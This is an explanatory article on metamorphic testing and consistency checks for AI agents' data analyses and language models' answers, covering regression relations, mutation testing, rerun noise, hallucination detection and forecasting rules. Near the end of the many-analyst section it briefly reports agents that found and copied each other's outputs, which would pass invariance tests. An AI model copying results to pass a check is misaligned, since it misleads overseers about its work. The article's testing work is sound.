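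An agent makes these choices again each time, so the changed table must also look like data it would treat the same way. If earnings are negative, for example, the agent may discard them as errors or be unable to take their logarithms. A safer way to reverse the slope's sign is to replace x with 6 − x, so that 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The slope must then become −0.6, and every value is still plausible. For schooling, the new column could be the number of years by which a worker falls short of some maximum.

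Labels also have to stay accurate and informative when the tester changes the data. If the tester converts dollars to cents, the column's description has to change too. Renaming a column from "annual_earnings_usd" to "column_3" removes information that an agent may need to choose the right column, so a different answer could be reasonable because the question is now vaguer.

The tester also needs a tolerance. Luu and colleagues estimated from the data how far rounding could have moved each set of coefficients, and counted a violation only when the two sets differed by more than rounding could explain. A written report is much less precise than a program's output. A slope printed as 0.6 could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, so after y is doubled, any printed value from 1.1 to 1.3 is acceptable.

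*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* provides evidence that ignoring such conditions can cause false alarms. The paper studies mathematical models that find the best plan under given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. An earlier testing method set one number in the model, such as a capacity, to an extreme value and flagged the model if the best achievable result changed by less than 5%. In the paper's experiments, this method flagged 54.9% of correct models. A company with spare trucks can lose one without its costs changing, so a correct model's result may stay the same.

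The paper's own tests require only what optimisation theory guarantees. For example, more capacity may leave the best result unchanged but can never make it worse. Each test also checks that its precondition holds before it flags a model. These tests flagged none of the correct models. For error types that a test can catch only under certain conditions, certified preconditions also raised the detection rate from 23.5% to 70.0%.

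### Where relations come from

Regression is a convenient case because its relations can be derived from a textbook formula. In other fields, relations come from theory about the subject. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses properties such as conservation (a quantity like mass must stay constant), monotonicity and convergence (finer calculations must approach a limit). It calls a relation weak if a correct program can violate it. For instance, a simulation that advances in discrete time steps may conserve energy only approximately, although the physical law is exact.

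The group seeded 12 small scientific programs with faults that disturb one such property at a time. Relations aimed at the disturbed property had an average detection score of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.061 for relations aimed at another property. The difference was smaller than the researchers' preset threshold for a large effect. Still, the results suggest that testers should choose relations with a particular mistake in mind, and that even a well-chosen relation misses most faults.

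Theories about people and markets are a weaker basis for a relation. An economist may expect more schooling to go with higher earnings, but the data could refute that hypothesis. If the agent reports a negative slope, the tester has reason to look more closely but no proof of an error. The relations in the catalogue, by contrast, hold whatever the truth about schooling is.

Earlier work on machine-learning software offers ready-made sets of relations. *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) reuses 11 relations each for classifiers, linear regression and image-recognition networks, and *METTLE* (2018) extends the approach to unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for structure in data without labelled answers. The regression relations have proofs, but the classifier relations describe what users expect a classifier to do, so a correct algorithm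 may violate some of them.

Testers can also estimate a relation from data. Patel and Hierons (2019) tested software that calculates uniformity statistics, which measure how evenly values are spread, by fitting a regression model of how the outputs should be related. Their tests caught between 77.78% and 100% of the seeded faults. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes other sources of relations, including user manuals, tax law and existing tests. The tool MR-Scout searches open-source projects for tests that happen to check a relation and turns them into reusable ones.

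### Relations that language models propose

Since relations take expertise to write, researchers have asked language models to supply them. Luu, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Can ChatGPT advance software testing intelligence?*, had GPT-4 propose 100 relations for each of nine systems, and two experts judged them. The results for the six systems that involve ordinary calculation varied enormously:

| System | Valid relations out of 100 |
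|---|---|
| Sum of a list | 96 |
| Shortest path in a network | 37 |
| Sine function | 15 |
| Fourier analysis of a time series | 13 |
| Multiple linear regression | 8 |
| Weather forecasting | 0 |

One valid proposal for regression was that reordering the data points leaves the coefficients unchanged. An invalid one changed the estimation method, which amounts to testing a different program. Another stated that if missing values are replaced with a constant, the coefficients "may be affected". No result could violate that, so the experts classed it as unjustifiable. They could repair it by requiring the replacement values to lie on the regression line, so that the coefficients must stay the same. This is the relation of the added point (6, 5.8) in another form.

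Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a higher success rate in a larger study, *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?* They collected proposals from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 37 systems from earlier research, and 34.03% of GPT-3.5's proposals and 50.04% of GPT-4's were valid. More than four in five of the valid relations did not appear in earlier studies of the same systems, so the models were doing more than repeating published examples.

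These rates are probably out of date, because they all describe models from 2023 or earlier and today's models are far better at mathematics. Better instructions also help. Zheng and colleagues describe SVPrompt-MR, a method in which the model checks its own proposals against knowledge of the field and revises them after feedback from experts. For a program used in heat and flow safety calculations of the kind done for nuclear reactors, the method reproduced all 44 relations that experts had identified and found 24 more. But the survey warns that the shortage of relations may be replaced by a "validity bottleneck", with more proposals than people can vet. In addition to expert review, it recommends testing proposals against specifications and known constraints, and having different models criticise them.

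A more recent experiment shows that a sensible relation can still produce false alarms. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticMeta, a team of agents that reads a simulation model's specification, proposes and refines relations, and writes and checks the tests. Ordinary software then runs the tests. The agents all used GPT-5.4-mini.

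The researchers tried AgenticMeta on a simulation of a system that cools the lubricating oil of a ship's engine. A typical relation is that increasing the engine load, while holding the cooling water's inlet temperature and flow constant, should eventually make the oil hotter than in the source run. Over ten sessions, AgenticMeta averaged 15.8 relations and 55.7 tests per session, in about 16 minutes. The relations covered 60.47% of the requirements in the specification. Many of the remaining requirements were too general to test or concerned behaviour that the available inputs could not influence.

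An expert who reviewed the relations found them meaningful and consistent with the specification. Yet an average of 25.9% of the tests failed on a simulation that its designers had tested by hand. The researchers assumed the simulation was correct, so they counted these failures as false alarms. The rate ranged from 8.3% in the best session to 46.9% in the worst.

The faults were mostly in the details of timing and tolerance. In several failed tests, the output first moved in the predicted direction but then settled at a value that did not satisfy the relation. This is unsurprising because the system has a controller meant to return the oil to a set temperature. More load heats the oil at first, but whether the oil is still hotter at the end of the run depends on how well the controller compensates.

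To measure how many errors the tests would catch, the researchers altered the recorded outputs of tests that had passed, for example by replacing a temperature curve with its mirror image. The tests detected 56% of these alterations. This is weak evidence of how well they detect real programming faults, because the researchers changed the outputs and not the simulation itself.

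## What do a pass and a violation prove?

A valid metamorphic relation must hold if every output in the test is correct, so a violation means that at least one output is wrong. The tester can't tell from the violation which one. In the sine test described earlier, only the follow-up output was wrong, but a tester would need an oracle to know that. Similarly, suppose an agent reports a slope of $1,900 for the workers' table and $3,100 after the tester doubles all earnings. The correct slope for the original table could be $1,900, $1,550 (half of $3,100), or some other figure.

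A pass is weaker evidence than a violation, because two wrong outputs can satisfy the relation together. If a script wrongly leaves out everyone under 30 and computes a slope of $1,500, it will compute $3,000 when the earnings are doubled, and pass. The pass rules out only faults that would have broken this relation on these inputs. For a few problems, computer scientists have calculated how strong this evidence is.

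### Program checking

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of program checkers. A checker judges whether a program's output is right for one particular input. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives the two conditions it must meet. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must accept the output. If the output for this input is wrong, the checker must report a bug with very high probability. In the formal definition, the user chooses a number k, and the chance of missing the bug is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. (If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, either verdict is allowed.)

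Like a metamorphic test, a checker runs the program on several inputs related to the original one, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Suppose a program is meant to decide whether two networks of points and links, A and B, are identical apart from the labels on their points, and it outputs "different". The checker tosses a coin to pick A or B, relabels that network's points at random, and uses the program to compare the relabelled copy with A. If A and B are different, a correct program will return "same" exactly when the coin picked A. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either network, so the program's output matches the coin only half the time. A wrong answer therefore has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing 20 rounds.

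Most metamorphic relations have no such guarantee, because nobody has worked out how often a wrong answer would satisfy them.

### The linearity test

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a guarantee for an entire function instead of a single output. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that they aimed to test any program meant to compute a given function and then correct its remaining errors.

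A function f takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. Addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and strings are added bit by bit. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of strings x and y. Every linear function has a fixed set of positions in the string and returns 1 exactly when an odd number of those positions contain a 1.

With 50 bits there are more than 10³⁰ pairs, too many to check. The linearity test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and rejects the program if the equation fails. A linear function always passes. For other functions, let δ be the share of inputs on which f differs from the closest linear function. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that

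Pr[the test rejects f] ≥ min(2/9, δ/2).

Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, proved a stronger and simpler bound for functions of this kind:

Pr[the test rejects f] ≥ δ.

They report that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld had published a bound of 2δ/9, which also applies to functions between other finite groups. *Breaking the ε-Soundness Bound of the Linearity Test over GF(2)*, by Kaufman, Litsyn and Xie, later improved the bound for distances close to one half.

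If f differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs, each random test has at least a 10% chance of rejecting it, so the chance that it passes 44 tests in a row is at most 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. Passing all 44 is therefore strong evidence that f agrees with some linear function on more than 90% of inputs. Under the weaker bound of δ/2, the same assurance would take 90 tests.

That function may not be the right one. Suppose the program should return 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is 1, but it uses the first and third bits instead. It is linear, so it passes every linearity test, yet it is wrong on half of all inputs. A program that always returns 0 passes too. To find out which linear function a program computes, the tester needs some known answers. For an exactly linear program, the outputs for the n strings that contain a single 1 are enough.

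The mathematics also offers a way to locate an error. If f agrees with a linear function on all but a share δ of inputs, the tester can estimate that function's value at any string z by adding f(z + x) and f(x) for a random x. The sum is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Repeating this with different values of x and comparing the majority answer with f(z) shows whether f differs from the linear function at z. However, this is the linear function closest to the program, which may not be the intended one.

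A regression slope has a similar property. If two sets of y values share the same x values, the slope for their sum equals the sum of their slopes. The script that leaves out the intercept also passes this test, although its slope is wrong. The bounds do not carry over to an agent's analysis, because they require inputs chosen at random from a finite set and a program that always returns the same output for the same input. A tester who tries three hand-picked versions of a table has some evidence but no bound on the chance of error.

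### Measuring a set of relations

Where no theorem applies, testers can use mutation testing to measure how many faults their relations catch. They make small changes to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Each altered version is called a mutant, and a test "kills" it by detecting the change. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

This example uses the five-row table from the previous section. Each faulty script below contains one mistake, and the results table lists the slopes it computes before and after four changes to the data.

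| Script | Original data | Double every y | Add 10 to every y | Duplicate every row | Add x to every y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Omits the intercept | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.93 (violation) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Divides by the squared distances of y instead of x | 1 | 0.5 (violation) | 1 | 1 | 0.57 (violation) |
| Averages over n − 1 rows in the numerator but n in the denominator | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 (violation) | 2 (violation) |
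| Drops the row where x is 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The four relations kill three of the four mutants, for a score of 75%. But adding x to every y catches everything that doubling and duplicating catch, so the tester could discard those two relations and keep the same score. No relation in the table catches the script that drops the last row, but another from the catalogue does. Raising the last y value by 1 should increase the slope by 0.2, but this script's slope stays the same.

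Some changes to a program don't affect its results. For example, replacing Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) with Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ gives the same slope. No test can detect such a change, called an equivalent mutant, so testers should leave it out of the score. Recognising equivalent mutants can take a lot of work, even in small programs.

### How close relations come to an oracle

Liu and colleagues used mutation testing to compare metamorphic relations with a true oracle. They generated 4,733 mutants of five Java programs, which were 153 to 929 lines long and performed tasks such as multiplying matrices and finding a point's nearest neighbours. Students new to metamorphic testing took a three-hour course, then had 90 minutes per program to write relations. The instructors removed 11 invalid relations, leaving 99.

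The relations proved useful before the main experiment began, by exposing three real faults in two of the original programs. One was an array index of 0 that should have been 1. The researchers fixed these faults, then used the corrected programs as oracles, which meant that any difference between a mutant's output and the correct program's output counted as a detection. The lower benchmark was testing without an oracle, where only a crash reveals a fault. They calculated

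(faults the relations found − faults crashes revealed) / (faults the oracle found − faults crashes revealed).

A score of 0 means the relations are no better than waiting for crashes, and 1 means they match the oracle. The full sets of relations scored between 0.96 and 1.18 on the five programs. Scores above 1 were possible because the relations generated inputs that the oracle tests did not use. On average, three to six relations picked at random from a program's set were enough to score 0.9.

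Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own and 14 scored below 0.1. The researchers suspected that similar relations catch similar faults, so they asked four people with experience of the method to group the relations by similarity. They compared sets of relations drawn from different groups with sets of the same size drawn at random. The diverse sets found more faults on average across the five programs, though the improvement was not statistically significant for two of them. For all five programs, results also varied less from one diverse set to another than between random sets.

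A diverse set of relations is more likely to catch a fault than a set of similar ones. Suppose each of five relations catches a given fault with probability 0.3, which is close to the average for the regression relations in the previous section. If they catch faults independently, the chance that all five miss is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance that at least one catches the fault is 83%. If all five catch the same cases, that chance stays at 30%. If they form two independent groups, with identical relations inside each group, it is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

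A handful of relations will probably detect less when applied to an agent. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 runs per mutant, so they tried a set of four simple relations on about 200 different source inputs. Someone checking an agent's analysis usually has one dataset, and each new session costs money. The mutants also contained small coding faults, such as a wrong operator, whereas an agent can make a mistake about what to analyse. A script that wrongly drops every worker under 30, for example, can still satisfy every relation between slopes that the tester tries on the remaining workers.

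### Violations caused by noise

When a script gives the same output every time, the test needs only a tolerance for rounding, and a single violation beyond that tolerance proves a fault. But an agent can violate an invariance relation just because its answer changes from run to run.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured this kind of rerun disagreement in investment analysis. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, 300 management discussions of results from the quarterly filings of large US companies. For each one, the model estimated the probabilities that the evidence pointed to a fall of more than 5% in the share price over the next quarter, a rise of more than 5%, or something in between. The researchers averaged three readings and took the most likely outcome as the model's call. When the model read the same documents again,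 its call changed for 11.0% of them, compared with 8.8% for 297 transcripts of earnings calls.

The newsletter article *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026) described these as changes in a buy, hold or sell recommendation. The labels were bear, neutral and bull, and the model was instructed not to make a full investment recommendation. The 11% figure also understates the disagreement between single runs, because each call averaged three readings. Two individual readings of the same filing disagreed 16.3% of the time.

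Suppose a tester makes 100 harmless changes, such as reordering the paragraphs of 100 filings, and compares the model's call before and after each one. Even if the changes have no effect, an 11% rerun rate will produce about 11 violations, with the count falling between 5 and 17 about 96% of the time. With single readings, the rate is 16.3%, so the tester should expect about 16 violations, and usually between 9 and 24. Zero violations would be extremely unlikely at either rate.

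The tester therefore needs a baseline from identical reruns. Lee, Park and colleagues used one to judge the effect of having another model first condense a filing into 20 bullet points. A faithful summary should leave the call unchanged, which is an invariance relation. With a simple summary by GPT-5.4-mini, the call changed for 33.0% of filings, three times the baseline. Noise cannot explain most of these changes, but a tester who ignored the baseline would have attributed all of them to the summaries.

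The label can also change when the model's probabilities barely move. If the model gives a 41% probability to a rise and 40% to no large change, a tiny shift changes the predicted label. On average, rereading a filing moved only about 8 percentage points of probability from some outcomes to others. Comparing the probabilities would let a tester distinguish these borderline cases from real reversals.

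Code written for data analysis is unstable too. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models with two wordings of the instructions and four randomness settings, and found that outputs differed even between runs with the same settings. It recommends running each task many times and using models from at least two providers. The models in that study wrote their code in one attempt, so agents that can run and revise their code may be more or less consistent.

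### Tolerances and repeats

For a numerical answer, the tolerance should depend on how much the answer varies between identical reruns. Suppose the agent's slopes for the workers' table follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $60. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × $60, or about $85. If the tester allows differences of up to 1.96 times that, or about $166, a harmless change will cause a false alarm 5% of the time. For the doubling relation, the tester should first halve the follow-up slope, because doubling the earnings also doubles the noise.

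A tolerance of $166 lets many real errors through. Averaging reduces it. If the tester runs the agent m times on each version of the table and compares the averages, the tolerance becomes

1.96 × s × √(2/m),

where s is the standard deviation between reruns. With four runs on each version, it falls to $83. With 12, it falls to $48. Even then, a change that shifts the slope by $50 will trigger an alarm only about half the time, because noise is as likely to reduce the observed difference as to increase it. Catching a $50 shift 80% of the time would take about 23 runs on each version, or 46 in total.

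This calculation is misleading if the answers form clusters. Suppose the agent controls for region in half the sessions and reports a slope of about $1,900, while in the other half it does not and reports about $1,400. The average is $1,650, a slope the agent never reported. In this case, it makes more sense to compare how often the agent reaches each answer before and after the change.

Comparing rates takes many runs as well. Suppose 11 of 100 identical pairs disagree, while 20 of 100 changed pairs do. If the change had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. With 300 pairs of each kind and the same rates, that falls to about 0.2%. A tester with a limited budget will often learn more from one well-chosen relation with many repeats than from ten relations with one run each.

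Adding relations also adds false alarms. If each of 11 independent tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, a sound analysis will fail at least one of them 43% of the time. With an 11% rate, this rises to 72%. A common remedy is to divide the acceptable overall rate by the number of tests, which gives each test a false-alarm rate of 0.45%. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, even if the tests overlap, but it requires wider tolerances, so the tests will miss more faults.

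### How many alarms are real

What an alarm means also depends on how common faults are. Suppose 10% of analyses are faulty, and a set of tests catches 70% of the faulty ones but also raises an alarm for 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 analyses:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 160 alarms come from faulty analyses. The tests are still informative, because an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 44%, while a clean result lowers it to 3.6%. But a tester who rejected every analysis that raised an alarm would throw out 90 sound analyses along with the 70 faulty ones.

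With the same tests, 88% of alarms would be real if half of all analyses were faulty. Lowering the false-alarm rate also increases the share of alarms that are real. If 10% of analyses were faulty and the tests flagged only 2% of the sound ones, about 80% of alarms would be real.

The easiest response to an alarm is often to repeat the test. If the repeat is independent and has the same error rates, 49 of the 70 faulty analyses and nine of the 90 sound ones will raise a second alarm. The share of real alarms rises from 44% to 84%, but 21 faulty analyses pass the second round. Repeating a test only helps against random noise. If the relation itself is invalid, a sound analysis will violate it every time, and the repeats will make a false alarm look more convincing.

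### Disagreement without error

Two sessions can also disagree because each made a different reasonable choice. Research on human analysts has documented this for years. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) recounts that 29 teams analysing the same soccer dataset disagreed about the size and statistical significance of an effect, and that 73 teams testing one hypothesis about social policy disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In a third study, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on the same market data, and the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

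Gao and Xiao repeated the finance study with 150 AI agents. Each agent independently estimated yearly trends in six features of the market from the same ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents' estimates of the trend in trading volume had an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) of 10.69 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Both are legitimate measures of slightly different things. If the share price rises while the number of shares traded stays the same, only the dollar volume grows.

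Another choice reversed the direction of the median trend. One group of agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how strongly one price movement predicts the next. Those that used its absolute value found a median trend of +1.6% a year, while those that kept its sign found −0.6%. For this hypothesis and one other of the six, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variance, so a tester cannot always trace a disagreement to one decision.

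These results matter for tests that rerun a whole agent. Suppose the source session measures volume in dollars and the follow-up session, given the same table with its rows shuffled, measures it in shares. The two trends will differ by far more than any reasonable tolerance, although neither session made a mistake. The violation is a false alarm caused by the difference in method, but it does show that the question was too vague to have one answer.

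The tester can either state the method in the task or record each session's choices and compare only the sessions that match. Among agents that made the same choice between dollars and shares, the interquartile range was only 0.11 to 0.25 percentage points, roughly 40 to 100 times narrower than before, so the tester could use a much tighter tolerance. If the harmless change makes one method more common, that is still a finding about the agent's stability, but it does not prove that either answer is wrong.

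Some of the disagreement between agents comes from bad methods. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran and colleagues had a separate AI auditor check for failures such as badly constructed variables and unsuitable statistical tests. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86% of the reports passed this review. The results varied about as much as those in studies of human teams, and the choice of model and its assigned persona shifted the results even among the sound analyses. *ForkSCOPE* also reports that about a third of the 1,120 analytical decisions the researchers recovered did not fit their list of expected choices. Matching sessions on a fixed list of choices may therefore miss a choice that affects the result.

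Gao and Xiao propose testing the choices themselves. In their system, one agent lists the options for a published study, another rejects invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate, and a third runs every remaining combination. They applied it to ten published studies, producing 1,755 estimates. In one study, every valid combination agreed with the published direction of the effect, while in another only 22% did. The share that agrees measures how much a conclusion depends on method, which a pair of runs cannot measure.

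Agreement between sessions can be misleading too. When Gao and Xiao's agents revised their work after written reviews by other AI models, the spread of estimates barely changed. It shrank sharply after the agents read the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. In earlier trials without isolation, agents had found and copied each other's outputs. An agent that copies the old answer will pass any invariance test, so a tester should prevent the follow-up session from accessing the source session's files.

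## What have consistency checks found in language models' answers?

Some consistency checks ask a language model the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. Others ask different questions whose answers constrain one another. For example, a tester could ask an agent ten times what share of workers in the workers' table earn more than $50,000 a year. The tester could also ask what share earn more than $60,000, which cannot be larger. If the agent reports 35% above $50,000 and 38% above $60,000, at least one figure is wrong.

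### Repeating the question

In self-consistency, the model works through the same problem several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and the tester keeps the most common final answer. The share of runs that reach this answer is a rough measure of confidence. The method suits answers that are easy to count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. The tester collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the simplest version of the measure is

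H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For example, "$1,900 per year" and "1.9 thousand dollars a year" belong in the same group. If ten answers all fall into one group, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly into two groups, it is 0.69, and if each falls into its own group, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the answers are guesses.

SelfCheckGPT tests longer answers by asking the model the same question several more times and checking whether the new answers support the original one. As Sok, Luz and Haddam explain in *MetaRAG*, the reasoning is that true facts should stay the same from one answer to the next, while invented details should vary.

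Repeating an analysis has a good chance of exposing an invented number, such as a slope, because the agent will probably make up a different one next time. Repetition can miss an error like mistaking household income for personal earnings, because the agent may make the same mistake in every session and give consistent answers.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal question that ChatGPT answered incorrectly. When asked again, ChatGPT mostly gave similar wrong answers, so SelfCheckGPT gave the original answer a score of only 0.1, on a scale where 1 means most likely false.

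### Checking related statements

Yang and colleagues propose MetaQA, which asks the model about altered versions of its answer instead of repeating the question. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question in a short sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan."
2. The model writes several rewordings of the sentence and several negations of it.
3. The model judges each new sentence separately, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". If the original answer is right, it should accept every rewording and reject every negation.
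4. MetaQA gives each wrong judgment a score of 1 and each "not sure" a score of 0.5. It then averages the scores and flags the answer if the average reaches 0.5.

If the model rejects three of five rewordings and accepts two of five negations, the average is 5/10, so MetaQA flags the answer. In the legal example, the model failed to confirm the answer in any form, and the score was 1.0.

The researchers compared MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT on 1,582 questions, using four models from 2024 or earlier. For GPT-4o, 70% of the answers that MetaQA flagged were false, and it found 50% of all the false answers. The figures for SelfCheckGPT were 63% and 31%. MetaQA found a larger share of the false answers from all four models, by 14 to 43 percentage points.

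Temperature, a setting that controls randomness, may explain part of the gap. The paper reports running every model at 0.1, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, but it also reports that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5. If SelfCheckGPT's samples were generated at 0.1, the comparison put it at a disadvantage. MetaQA still missed half of GPT-4o's false answers, presumably because a model can affirm the same false claim however it is worded.

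MetaRAG, built by Sok and colleagues, adds outside evidence to consistency checks for chatbots that retrieve documents before answering. It splits an answer into individual facts, writes reworded and negated versions of each, and has a model compare these versions with the retrieved text. The answer receives the score of its worst fact rather than the average, which would barely change if a long report had one invented figure among 147 numbers. The researchers evaluated MetaRAG on only 67 answers, all based on one company's internal documents.

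### Consistency without an answer key

MetaQA's evaluation used questions with known answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted to test models on problems that no human could mark. Their framework, which they acknowledge is a form of metamorphic testing, relies on relations that people can verify.

The researchers began with chess, where programs have long been better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board should not change the rating. The researchers tried seven such changes on each of 200,000 positions. The largest difference between ratings exceeded 0.1 for 6.1% of positions and 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions. They had configured the program to be deterministic, so variation between repeated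 runs cannot explain these differences.

Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold. An algorithm that evolved positions to maximise the inconsistency found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Failure rates measured on random inputs can therefore understate how badly a system does on difficult ones.

The language models of 2023 made more obvious mistakes, such as violating monotonicity relations. GPT-4 sometimes predicted a worse sporting world record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a world record can never get worse. When GPT-3.5 Turbo made bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail after the researchers added crimes to the defendant's criminal record.

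### Forecasts

Forecasting resembles quantitative analysis because its answers are numbers that nobody can look up yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops ten rules for probabilities. In the table, F(P) is the probability a forecaster assigns to event P.

| Rule | Requirement | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 50% that a candidate wins, 60% that the candidate does not |
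| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 50% for one wording, 60% for the other |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 50% that a team wins a tournament, 40% that it survives the group stage |
| Conjunction | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | 70% for P, 60% for Q, 20% for both |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | 70% for P, 50% for Q if P happens, 50% for both |

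The conjunction rule limits the probability that two events both happen. If P has a 70% chance and Q has a 60% chance, the chance that at least one of them does not happen is at most 30% + 40% = 70%, so the chance that both happen is at least 30%. It is at most 60%, because the chance of both cannot exceed the chance of Q alone.

The tester also needs a violation score, which is zero when the forecasts satisfy the rule and grows as they depart from it. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculate the arbitrage profit, which is the amount a trader could guarantee whatever happens. In their market, a trader who moves the probability of an event from f to p receives ln(p/f) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) dollars if it does not. A negative amount is a loss.

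For the candidate with a 50% forecast of winning and a 60% forecast of not winning, the trader's best move is to lower the forecasts to about 45% and 55%, so that they add up to 100%. If the candidate wins, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first bet and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If the candidate loses, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second. The profit is about one cent either way.

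For the negation rule, the guaranteed profit has an exact formula. If f is the forecast for an event and g is the forecast for its negation, it is

V = −2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

When g = 1 − f, the expression in the outer brackets is 1 and V is zero. Tiny fluctuations barely raise V, which is only 0.0001 for forecasts of 50% and 51%. The researchers counted a violation when V reached 0.01, roughly its value for 50% and 60%.

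This measure penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but their score is 0.057, more than five times as high. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second implies a 1% chance. The researchers also used a statistical measure that compares the forecasts with those of an imaginary forecaster who simulates the future many times and counts how often each event occurs.

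### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The outcomes were all known by the time of the study, but they occurred after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote groups of related questions based on these, and each forecaster answered every question separately. Most forecasters were tested on 500 groups per rule.

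The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They then calculated the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across the forecasters. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that the two rose together without exception.

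| Rule | o1-mini's violations, website questions | o1-mini's violations, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

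Across all ten rules, the correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations were higher for the statistical measure, at 0.85 and 0.66. So before any outcome is known, consistency gives some indication of which forecasters will be more accurate.

But models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Paleka and colleagues found that error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The arbitrage measure was only slightly more informative than this exam, which contains no forecasting. The correlations for individual rules are also uncertain because the study included so few forecasters.

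The conditional rule was the best predictor of the five in the table, possibly because it is harder to satisfy without thinking about the events. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase, consequence and conjunction rules, but fails the conditional rule because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4o mini by making it more consistent. Their program asked related questions, found the trader's best prices, and used those as the new forecasts. The adjusted forecasts broke the targeted rule less often, but they did not reliably follow other rules better or predict outcomes more accurately. Consistency can therefore be a useful sign of a forecaster's accuracy, but a poor one if the forecaster has been tuned to be consistent.

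### Rewording the input

Probabilities follow exact rules, but many relations used to test language models depend on two texts having the same meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence followed from another, rated sentiment, and identified how two people or things were related.

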